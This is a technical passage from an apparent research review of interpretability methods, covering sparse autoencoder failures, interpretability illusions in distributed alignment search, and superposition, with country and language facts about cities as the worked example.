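An SAE may also leave out one of two facts, which the first version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) calls feature occlusion. The paper's SAEs tended to learn only the larger of two task-relevant concepts, even when the sizes differed only slightly, and the same happened in toy models. The reason is that SAEs are trained to reduce squared error. If the country direction has length 1.1 and the language direction has length 1.0, leaving out the language adds 1.00 to the error, while leaving out the country adds 1.21. The loss doesn't measure how much later layers depend on either one.

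The sparsity setting can greatly affect how many of the right features an SAE finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by another group on artificial data built from 128 known features. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't check their choice of $k$ this way.

### Splitting, absorption and rare cities

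In *feature splitting*, several narrower features replace a single broad one. A small dictionary might have one feature that is active on every French city, while a larger one might have separate features for cities in northern France, cities in the south and French cities in sports reports. To change a city's country, an experimenter then has to copy all the relevant features, and a mask that misses one will transfer only part of the fact.

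*Feature absorption* is harder to work around. In the earlier example, the "India" feature had absorbed the information that Mumbai is in Asia, so copying the "Asia" feature from Mumbai to Paris transferred nothing, which lowers the Cause score. Copying "India" instead would transfer the continent, but also the country and anything else the feature encodes, which would lower the Isolation score.

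*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs, using features for the first letter of a word. To detect splitting, the researchers trained classifiers that could use only $k$ dictionary features. If accuracy jumps when $k$ goes from 1 to 2, two features probably share the concept. Accuracy jumped for words beginning with L but not N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in SAEs that were both wider and sparser. First letters are similar to facts about cities in that a word determines its first letter just as a city determines its country.

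Makelov and colleagues (2024) found more extreme splitting. The order of the two names has only two possible values, yet their SAEs often represented it with many features that had no clear meaning. Splitting could also partly explain why Hoang and colleagues found that masks select thousands of features for a city's country, although masks may also select unnecessary features.

Rare cities are a problem for SAEs because the training loss is an average over text. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and removes an error of $a^2$ each time, it lowers the average loss by $p\,a^2$. A feature for a town that appears once in a million tokens therefore lowers the loss by a thousandth as much as an equally strong feature that appears once in a thousand. An SAE with a limited dictionary tends to drop the town or represent it with a more general feature, such as "small European town".

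Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that coverage matters. Specialized SAEs improve access to rare concepts by changing the training text and how heavily the loss weights it. On the same artificial data, a method that assigns target frequencies to groups of features recovered every true feature when its targets covered the real frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the targets did not.

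However, rarity probably explains little of the gap on the city benchmarks, because Huang and colleagues kept the entities whose facts Llama2-7B recalled most accurately, and Chaudhary and Geiger used only 40 cities with one-token names. Rarity would matter more for someone editing facts about obscure places. A larger dictionary might cover more of these places, but the Gemma Scope results suggest that it could also increase absorption.

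### What a good dictionary could achieve

To find out whether these failures are inevitable, Makelov and colleagues built dictionaries from labels and used them as a standard for SAEs. They labeled each sentence in the name task with three attributes: the name that should complete it, the repeated name and the order in which the two first appear. The feature for an attribute value is the average activation of sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. For the answer "Mary", this gives

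$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

To change the answer from John to Mary, they subtracted one feature from the activation and added the other:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{John}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$$

An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation patched in from a sentence with the new name. The supervised features gave precise control over all three attributes.

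In the basic test, each SAE edit removed one feature and added one, as the supervised edit did. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionaries, but two newer designs, top-k SAEs and gated SAEs, were competitive. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The first version of the study had concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised features, and the results from the newer designs changed that conclusion. Freezing an SAE's decoder directions at their random starting values made control significantly worse, so the learned directions did contribute.

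This shows that the sparse dictionary format doesn't prevent separate control. But the successful SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences. Standard SAEs trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task, and the main comparison of newer designs included only task-trained SAEs. So a new design alone might not be enough for the general-purpose SAEs in the city benchmarks.

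The test was also easier than RAVEL. In its more flexible version, the researchers chose, for each sentence, the features that brought the activation closest to the real target, whereas a RAVEL mask has to use the same features for every city. The attributes were also easier to separate, because names and word order can vary independently. By contrast, a "Japan" feature computed by averaging over Japanese cities would also contain most of what the model represents about speaking Japanese.

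Still, these supervised features may be a better standard for SAEs than DAS is. Computing them takes labels, but unlike DAS, it doesn't use the model's answers after a patch as a training signal. At least on this task, precise control didn't require that signal.

### A patch that takes a dormant route

DAS searches for any direction whose patching produces the desired answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a direction can work even if the model doesn't normally use it. They call this an interpretability illusion.

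The following example adapts one from Lamsiyah and colleagues. A model represents Paris as $(0, 0, 0)$ and Tokyo as $(2, 0, 1)$. Its later layers compute $x_2 + x_3$ and answer "France" if the result is 0 and "Japan" if it is 1. The coordinate $x_1$ differs between the cities but has no effect on the answer. The coordinate $x_2$ could affect the answer but is 0 for both cities, so it is dormant. Only $x_3$ normally determines the country. The table shows what happens when we copy different parts of Tokyo's vector into Paris's:

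| What the patch copies | Patched vector | $x_2 + x_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | Japan |
| $x_1$ | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | France |
| $x_2$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | France |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | France |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Japan |

The last patch works although $x_3$ never changes. The direction mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the patch takes the difference between the cities from $x_1$ and writes half of it into $x_2$. Copying both coordinates in full has no effect, which exposes the trick. In general, the illusory direction combines two unit vectors at right angles:

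$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

Patching along $\mathbf{v}$ from source to base moves the activation along the dormant direction by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_s - \mathbf{x}_b)$$

MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the down-projection maps 14,336 neuron activations to 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

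They also found the effect in factual recall. There, they showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME's. Such an edit can create a route through an MLP layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had shown little sign of them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to both the test and the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). The test splits a direction into a part that affects the down-projection's output and a part that doesn't, then patches along only the first part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. On input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is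 twice the second unit plus the third.

Both groups agree that the third unit carries the signal. Copying it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. But the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the effective part of the third unit's direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that part gives an output of only 1.8. The test therefore wrongly rejects the third unit. Wu and colleagues say this happens because natural activations usually vary partly along directions that don't affect the next layer. They regard this as a fact about distributed representations, not an illusion.

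Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching the DAS direction in the MLP layers produced the desired name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves 91.6% of the original sentences. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a graded measure, the change in the gap between the two names' logits. Wu and colleagues see the low success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on how the Alpaca model solves a simple reasoning task, DAS reached about 85% even in tests outside its training distribution.

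The reply shows that the test is unreliable and that the GPT-2 example is weak. It doesn't rule out patches like the one in the table, which changes the answer every time without altering the coordinate that normally determines it. Such a patch would still meet the definition of separability used here, because it could change the country while preserving the language. It would show that someone can control the two facts separately, but not that the model represents them separately.

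In Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS kept its lead over coordinates on cities absent from training, though the lead was only about half as large as on new prompt templates. DAS had therefore not just memorized the training cities. This result doesn't rule out a dormant route, which could also generalize if the disconnected part of the direction varied with the country for new cities too. That problem may be less likely here because DAS acted on the residual stream in the city experiments, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patches there are less prone to it than patches inside an MLP block.

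### Patches that leave the natural range

A dormant route opens only when a patch creates an activation that doesn't occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that interventions commonly create such activations. They tested three methods: adding an average difference between two groups, reconstructing a vector with an SAE, and DAS. With each method, the distributions of natural and altered activations differed by more than samples of natural activations did from each other.

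Coordinate patches can also produce values outside the natural range. Suppose the natural values of two coordinates fill a disk of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and keeping the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disk, 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce values outside almost any natural region, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

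Leaving the natural range is often harmless, for example when the extra change lies along directions that have no effect on later layers, but it can also be misleading. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a patch switches the output from class B to class A as intended, but for one input it does so by activating a hidden unit that no natural input of either class activates. When they extended the network so that another input could vary, the same patch sometimes led to a third class. A patch that moves Paris to Japan could likewise preserve the language on every tested prompt but change it on others, so its Isolation score would be too high.

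To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls each patched vector toward the average of natural vectors with the same attribute values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought patched vectors closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a separate test on artificial data, a modified version of the loss helped DAS directions transfer to classes absent from training. Runs that departed further from the natural distribution transferred worse.

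This remedy is hard to apply to facts about Paris. If the goal is a city in Japan where people speak French, there are no natural vectors to average. The modified loss handles one attribute at a time, so an experimenter could perhaps take the country part from Japanese cities and the language part from French-speaking ones, but the model never produces that combination on its own.

### Nonlinear maps

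If DAS measured how far two facts can be separated, no other method should do much better in the same place. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition based on *MIB*, suggests otherwise. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two methods from the one team that entered the relevant track. Both extend DAS with a *featurizer*, a function that turns an activation vector into the units to patch. One adds a tanh function, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The other also adds a small neural network during training:

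$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \tanh(W_d\mathbf{h})$$

GeLU is another nonlinear function, and training learns $W_u$ and $W_d$. On the city task in Llama-3.1 8B, the tanh version raised the best-layer score from 64 to 79 for country, from 70 to 79 for language and from 83 to 89 for continent. The version with the extra network scored almost the same. On addition, where the target is the carried digit, the tanh version did no better than DAS. SAE features therefore trail the best supervised method by more than they trail DAS, at least on the city task.

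A more flexible method can score higher without giving better evidence about the model. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive featurizer could learn the attribute itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. Researchers have faced the same problem with classifiers that memorize their training examples.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map between activations and the variables of an algorithm can be arbitrarily powerful, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can match any algorithm. For example, a powerful enough map could identify the city a vector represents and put its country and language into separate slots, like a lookup table. After an experimenter changes the country slot, the inverse map only has to return some vector that makes the model give the required answers.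 The facts would then be separate in the map even if they were not separate in the model.

Most researchers avoid this by using linear maps, because they hypothesize that models represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a successful match means little without an assumption of this kind about how models represent features. If the map can be nonlinear, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

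Linear methods also differ in how much they can adapt to the answers. A set of 128 DAS directions in Llama2-7B contains 524,288 learned numbers, although requiring the directions to be at right angles to each other removes some of that freedom. A mask over the model's residual coordinates involves 4,096 choices, and a mask over Huang and colleagues' dictionary would involve 16,384. The extra freedom may account for some of DAS's lead over both masks.

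### Conditions for a fair comparison

An experiment needs to intervene on the same vector, at the same layer and token, for every method to show whether dictionary features are worse units or were only tested under less favorable conditions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison that used different layers. On CLaS-Bench, a test of steering a model's output into 32 languages, directions computed from residual activations at layer 20 scored 84.5, while directions computed from SAE features at layer 25 scored 42.3. SAEs were available at only five layers. The experiment kept the reconstruction error in place, so lost information doesn't explain the gap, but the difference in layers might explain some of it.

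A fair comparison also requires giving the methods the same supervision. Researchers can compare dictionary features with coordinates by training masks on counterfactual answers, as Chaudhary and Geiger did. DAS has an additional advantage, because it uses those answers to learn the directions themselves. A useful further test would compare directions computed from labels alone, like the supervised features for the name task, with dictionary features also chosen from labels. If the label-based directions did as well as DAS, the dictionary would be the cause of the gap. If they did as badly as the SAE features, the training signal would be the more likely cause.

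A comparison of dictionary features with DAS directions should match the number of units on each input as well as in total. Only a few of the dictionary features that a mask selects are active on Paris, whereas every DAS direction has a value for every city. Makelov and colleagues addressed this by giving their top-k SAEs three active features, the same number as the supervised dictionary, and replacing one feature at a time.

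Even replacing one feature can overwrite everything if the dictionary has a separate feature for each city. An experiment should therefore match the size of the change as well. To measure it, Makelov and colleagues calculate what share of the reconstruction each feature contributes:

$$w_i = \frac{(f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i)^{\top}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_d)}{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_d\|_2^2}$$

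The shares add up to 1, and an edit's size is the total share of the features it removes. A comparison that includes coordinates and DAS could instead measure size as the distance between the original and patched vectors, with random changes of the same length as a control. FeatureEdit's comparison with neuron editing did not match edits by size.

Finally, the test cities should not be used to train the directions or choose the units. They should also include cities where the usual link between the facts does not hold. A direction that tracks the French language could be mistaken for a country direction if tested only on Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Montreal and Geneva would reveal the mistake, because people there speak French but neither city is in France.

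## What do the results say about superposition and polysemantic neurons?

When researchers copy single coordinates from Tokyo's representation to Paris's, several facts often change together. One explanation is superposition, in which the model has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. But a neuron can be polysemantic even when the model has more dimensions than features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by feature directions rather than by neurons. Under this definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a given accuracy.

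### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two facts about a city along the directions

$$\mathbf{u} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad \mathbf{v} = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

These have length 1 and are at right angles. Later layers answer "France" if the value along $\mathbf{u}$ is positive and "Japan" if it is negative. They choose between "French" and "Japanese" in the same way, from the value along $\mathbf{v}$. Paris has the values (1, 1) and Tokyo has (−1, −1), so the neurons' activations are (0.2, 1.4) for Paris and (−0.2, −1.4) for Tokyo. Copying from Tokyo to Paris gives:

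| What the patch copies | Patched activations | Along $\mathbf{u}$ (country) | Along $\mathbf{v}$ (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| Neuron 2 | (0.2, −1.4) | −0.68 | −1.24 |
| The direction $\mathbf{u}$ | (−1.4, 0.2) | −1 | 1 |

Copying neuron 1 changes neither answer, and copying neuron 2 changes both. Only the patch along $\mathbf{u}$ changes Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. Neuron 1 has a larger entry in $\mathbf{u}$ than neuron 2, but it looks irrelevant because the two facts push it in opposite directions and nearly cancel, which leaves little to copy.

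The layer has two dimensions, which is enough space for its two facts. If we rotate the axes to line up with $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, each new axis carries one fact. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes the same situation, where features at right angles to each other hardly interfere, but the neurons are polysemantic because the features don't line up with them.

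### Three features in two dimensions

Now suppose that a layer with two neurons has three features, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads feature $i$ by taking the inner product $r_i = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. Any two of the three directions have an inner product of −½, so adding $\mathbf{d}_1$ to the activations raises $r_1$ by 1 and lowers each of the other readouts by ½. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a rotation leaves every inner product unchanged. No edit to $\mathbf{x}$ can change only one readout, because the three directions sum to zero and so the three readouts always sum to zero.

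A model can still use such a layer if it applies a threshold to the readouts and if few features are active at once. The table shows what happens when active features have the value 1 and a ReLU sets negative readouts to zero:

| Active features | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

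When one feature is active, the threshold removes all the interference. When two are active, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are active, the information is lost. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an active feature overlaps with another only about 2% of the time. If each is active on 50% of inputs, this rises to 75%.

Positive interference is harder to filter out, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats it as the harmful kind. A model can remove small positive errors by subtracting a small amount from each readout before the threshold, but this also weakens the features that should be active.

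Sparse activity reduces interference between facts about different cities more than between facts about the same city. "France" and "Japan" are rarely active on the same token, but "France", "Europe" and "French" should all be active on "Paris". If the second feature in the example is already active and a patch adds the first, the second readout falls from 1 to ½, and the threshold doesn't restore it.

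### What 95% on country and continent shows

In GPT-2 small, distributed alignment search (DAS) separated country from continent with a score of about 95. It used an orthogonal rotation to turn the 768 residual coordinates into 768 new axes, and a mask to divide those axes into two groups. This is a larger version of the example with $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. Chaudhary and Geiger likewise interpret the result as evidence of polysemantic neurons that a rotation can disentangle. The model distributes the two facts across coordinates, but the result can be explained without more features than dimensions.

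Residual coordinates don't form a privileged basis, so it is no surprise that they are polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis.

A high DAS score doesn't rule out superposition either. In the example with three features, moving along the direction (0.87, 0.5) raises the first readout by 0.87, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.87. An experimenter who tested only the first two would find perfect separation. Chaudhary and Geiger tested only two attributes, so their patches might also have changed a city's language undetected. And on any one prompt, the vectors for their 40 cities span at most 40 of the 768 dimensions, so the test provides little evidence about how the layer represents everything the model knows.

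### Evidence for superposition itself

The clearest evidence comes from small networks whose features researchers choose themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of feature values $\mathbf{f}$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{f}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{f}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

A network with two dimensions for five features kept more of the features when they were zero more often. When the features were always active, it kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions.

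The loss explains why. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, and with all features equally important, it is

$$\sum_i \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{w}_i + b_j)^2$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first sum rewards the network for representing more features. The second penalizes overlap, but if the offsets $b_j$ are zero, it penalizes only positive overlap. The inner products of −½ in the earlier example would therefore cost nothing.

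These experiments show that networks can learn superposition, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this generalizes to real models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the degree of superposition in toy models with 1,000 features changed with weight decay, a training setting that usually shrinks a network's weights.

In a language model, one could look for more recoverable features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure how well a decoder's estimate $\hat f_i$ recovers feature $i$ with

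$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

The number of features that reach a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions, depends on the decoder. When two rarely active features share one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU can bring both features' scores close to 1, while the best linear decoder reaches only ½.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers count the features in a dictionary instead. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, surely far more than the layer has dimensions. But the researchers chose that number, and about 65% of those features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so are not necessarily features of the model, because a large dictionary can be fitted to any set of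 vectors. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

A large dictionary shows that a model can be described using more features than it has dimensions, but not that the model itself has that many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

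More direct evidence would come from measuring interference, by changing one feature and checking whether the others change as much as the angles between their directions predict. In research on factual recall, the closest work to this is a study of weight edits.

### Interference between edits

Editing methods such as ROME can change one fact with little damage, but the damage grows when researchers make many edits in a row. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to overlap between the representations of different facts.

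A ROME edit also changes the MLP block's output for other subjects, by the factor $c(\mathbf{h})$ times the change it makes at its own key (the vector of MLP neuron activations at the edited subject). Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the change that edit $i$ makes at its key $\mathbf{k}_i$, and write the factor for another key $\mathbf{k}_j$ as $p(\mathbf{k}_i, \mathbf{k}_j)$. As $n$ edits turn the down-projection from $W_0$ into $W_n$, the output for a fact that nobody meant to change shifts by the sum of these effects:

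$$W_n\mathbf{k}_j - W_0\mathbf{k}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\mathbf{k}_i, \mathbf{k}_j)\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \qquad p(\mathbf{k}_i, \mathbf{k}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_j}{\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_i}$$

As before, $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together. If edit $i$ changes anything, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is nonzero, so the edit leaves fact $j$ unchanged only when $p(\mathbf{k}_i, \mathbf{k}_j) = 0$. This requires the two keys to be orthogonal under the inner product $\mathbf{a}^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{b}$, or equivalently, at right angles after *whitening*, which multiplies each key by $C^{-1/2}$ so that common patterns of activation count for less.

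For example, the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary inner product of 3, mostly because the first neuron is strongly active for both. If $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whitening turns the keys into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. This kind of edit can then change one fact without affecting the other, even though both use the same two neurons.

Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for every pair among 128 facts, in all layers of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero and the average was zero, but a few were large. In the last layers of Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between the original keys did not.

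They also report that larger models have less superposition, citing the higher kurtosis of the overlaps in those models. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. It is a poor measure of how much facts overlap, because halving every overlap would halve the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged. The plots of the overlaps for GPT-2 and GPT-J are better evidence, because they show the values becoming more concentrated near zero as the models get larger.

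The longer preprint, *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), lists the pairs of facts with the greatest overlap in the first layer. In GPT-J, seven pairs had an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. Hu and colleagues attribute the high values to close relationships between the facts. One of the seven, for example, concerns the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. But another concerns the makers of Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, and the pairs just below the top seven include Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000 and Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX.

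A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. The first MLP block in GPT-J receives only the embedding of the current token, so two names with the same last token must produce the same key. These overlaps would then show that the first layer is a bad place to edit, not that the model stores the two facts in the same directions.

More generally, overlapping keys don't establish superposition, because a key is the activation pattern for a whole subject, not a feature. Suppose three features are at right angles in three dimensions, and one subject activates the first and third while another activates the second and third. If $C$ is the identity matrix, $p = \tfrac12$, although no two features overlap. Two Russian writers should have overlapping keys if the model represents anything they have in common. Nearly perpendicular directions aren't evidence that training arranged them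 for storage either, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

The formula does explain how many small overlaps could add up to serious damage. In another experiment in the preprint, repeated ROME edits gradually lowered GPT-J's confidence in unrelated facts until it no longer recalled them. Hu and colleagues say the interference grows linearly, but their finding that overlaps average zero suggests some of it cancels. If 1,000 edits each had an overlap of size 0.01 with a fact and all pushed its output the same way, the total change would be 10 times what a single edit does to its own target. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.3 times that amount.

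ROME's keys identify subjects, not attributes, which is again the main limitation for the Paris question. Orthogonal keys would stop an edit to Paris from affecting Marseille, but the edit could still change the model's answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

### Pairs that resist separation

In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could not cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of their five supervised methods. On new prompt templates, DAS trained only to change a city's language succeeded 54% of the time and preserved 28% of the other answers. Adding a reward for preserving those answers raised the share preserved to 90% but lowered the success rate to 20%.

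Even the multi-task version's Isolation score of 82.7 for country on new cities is consistent with a near-total failure to separate country from language. The losses across the five other attributes add up to 86.5 percentage points, and language alone could account for nearly all of them.

If these failures came from a shortage of dimensions, we might expect unrelated attributes to resist separation as often as related ones. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference from such a shortage incidental and distinguishes it from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. In its example, a model represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors interfere with each other, as do heads and tails, but there is no interference between the two sets. Country and language look more like a structural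 case. The agreement between the five methods supports this only weakly, since they all used the same token position in one model.

The toy models suggest how such a structure could form. When Elhage and colleagues made two features always active together, their networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. If two features are 60 degrees apart, raising one by 1 raises the other's readout by ½, and a threshold at zero doesn't remove this positive change. With even less room, the networks merged features $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and dropped the difference between them. A complete merger of country and language is unlikely in Llama2-7B, because the model needs the difference to answer correctly about a French-speaking city outside France. Partial overlap is more plausible and could be useful, since *From Data Statistics to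 Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between correlated features can reinforce the signal.

However, the failures could occur without any of this. As with continent, the model might derive a city's language partly from its country in a later layer.

Latitude and longitude need a different explanation, because they are only weakly related. Linear classifiers did even worse on the longitude of new cities (13% correct) than on their latitude. The model may therefore have directions that work for new cities but that the methods didn't find. All five methods are also linear, so they can't rule out a nonlinear separation.

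### Three readings of the record

Supporters of SAEs can argue that facts are in superposition and current dictionaries are too poor to recover them. Models lose knowledge when they run on SAE reconstructions, which is good evidence that the dictionaries are poor. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, and their SAEs explained as little as 65% of the variance in the activations. But the city experiments barely test whether the facts are in superposition, since a rotation was enough in GPT-2 small. The argument is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always blame a failure on the dictionary. It would be easier to test if they predicted how good a dictionary must be to match DAS on new cities.

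A fact may instead occupy a subspace of several dimensions, which would make it a mistake to look for a single direction. DAS usually worked better with more directions, and the successful patches in Llama2-7B replaced about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160. This isn't strong evidence, however, because the benchmark has 158 countries, and one direction per country could span nearly as many dimensions. An attribute such as "country" can therefore need a large subspace even if each of its values has a single direction.

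Continent would make a better test, because its six values need only five dimensions to distinguish them. In layer 1 of GPT-2 small, DAS copied 21% of the dimensions, about 160, to change the continent. But the training didn't penalize it for copying more dimensions than it needed, so this doesn't show that the continent occupies a large subspace. Latitude and longitude are also good candidates, since a model could represent a location as a point on a map, without a separate direction for each coordinate. Nobody has yet shown that Llama2-7B does this at the layer where the methods failed. If it does, an SAE would have to approximate the map with many features that each cover a region, and copying them would usually change both coordinates.

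The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found suggest a third reading, that MLP neurons are less polysemantic than researchers thought. This is compatible with all the findings on residual coordinates, because a rotation can make those coordinates polysemantic without affecting the MLP neurons. A polysemantic MLP neuron is therefore better evidence of superposition than a polysemantic coordinate, since the nonlinearity makes features more likely to align with individual neurons.

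However, even if a task's circuit is small, its neurons may take part in many other tasks. One of the two Dallas neurons, for instance, responded mainly to Houston. Researchers could measure this overlap by counting how many of the neurons that matter for a city's country also matter for its language.
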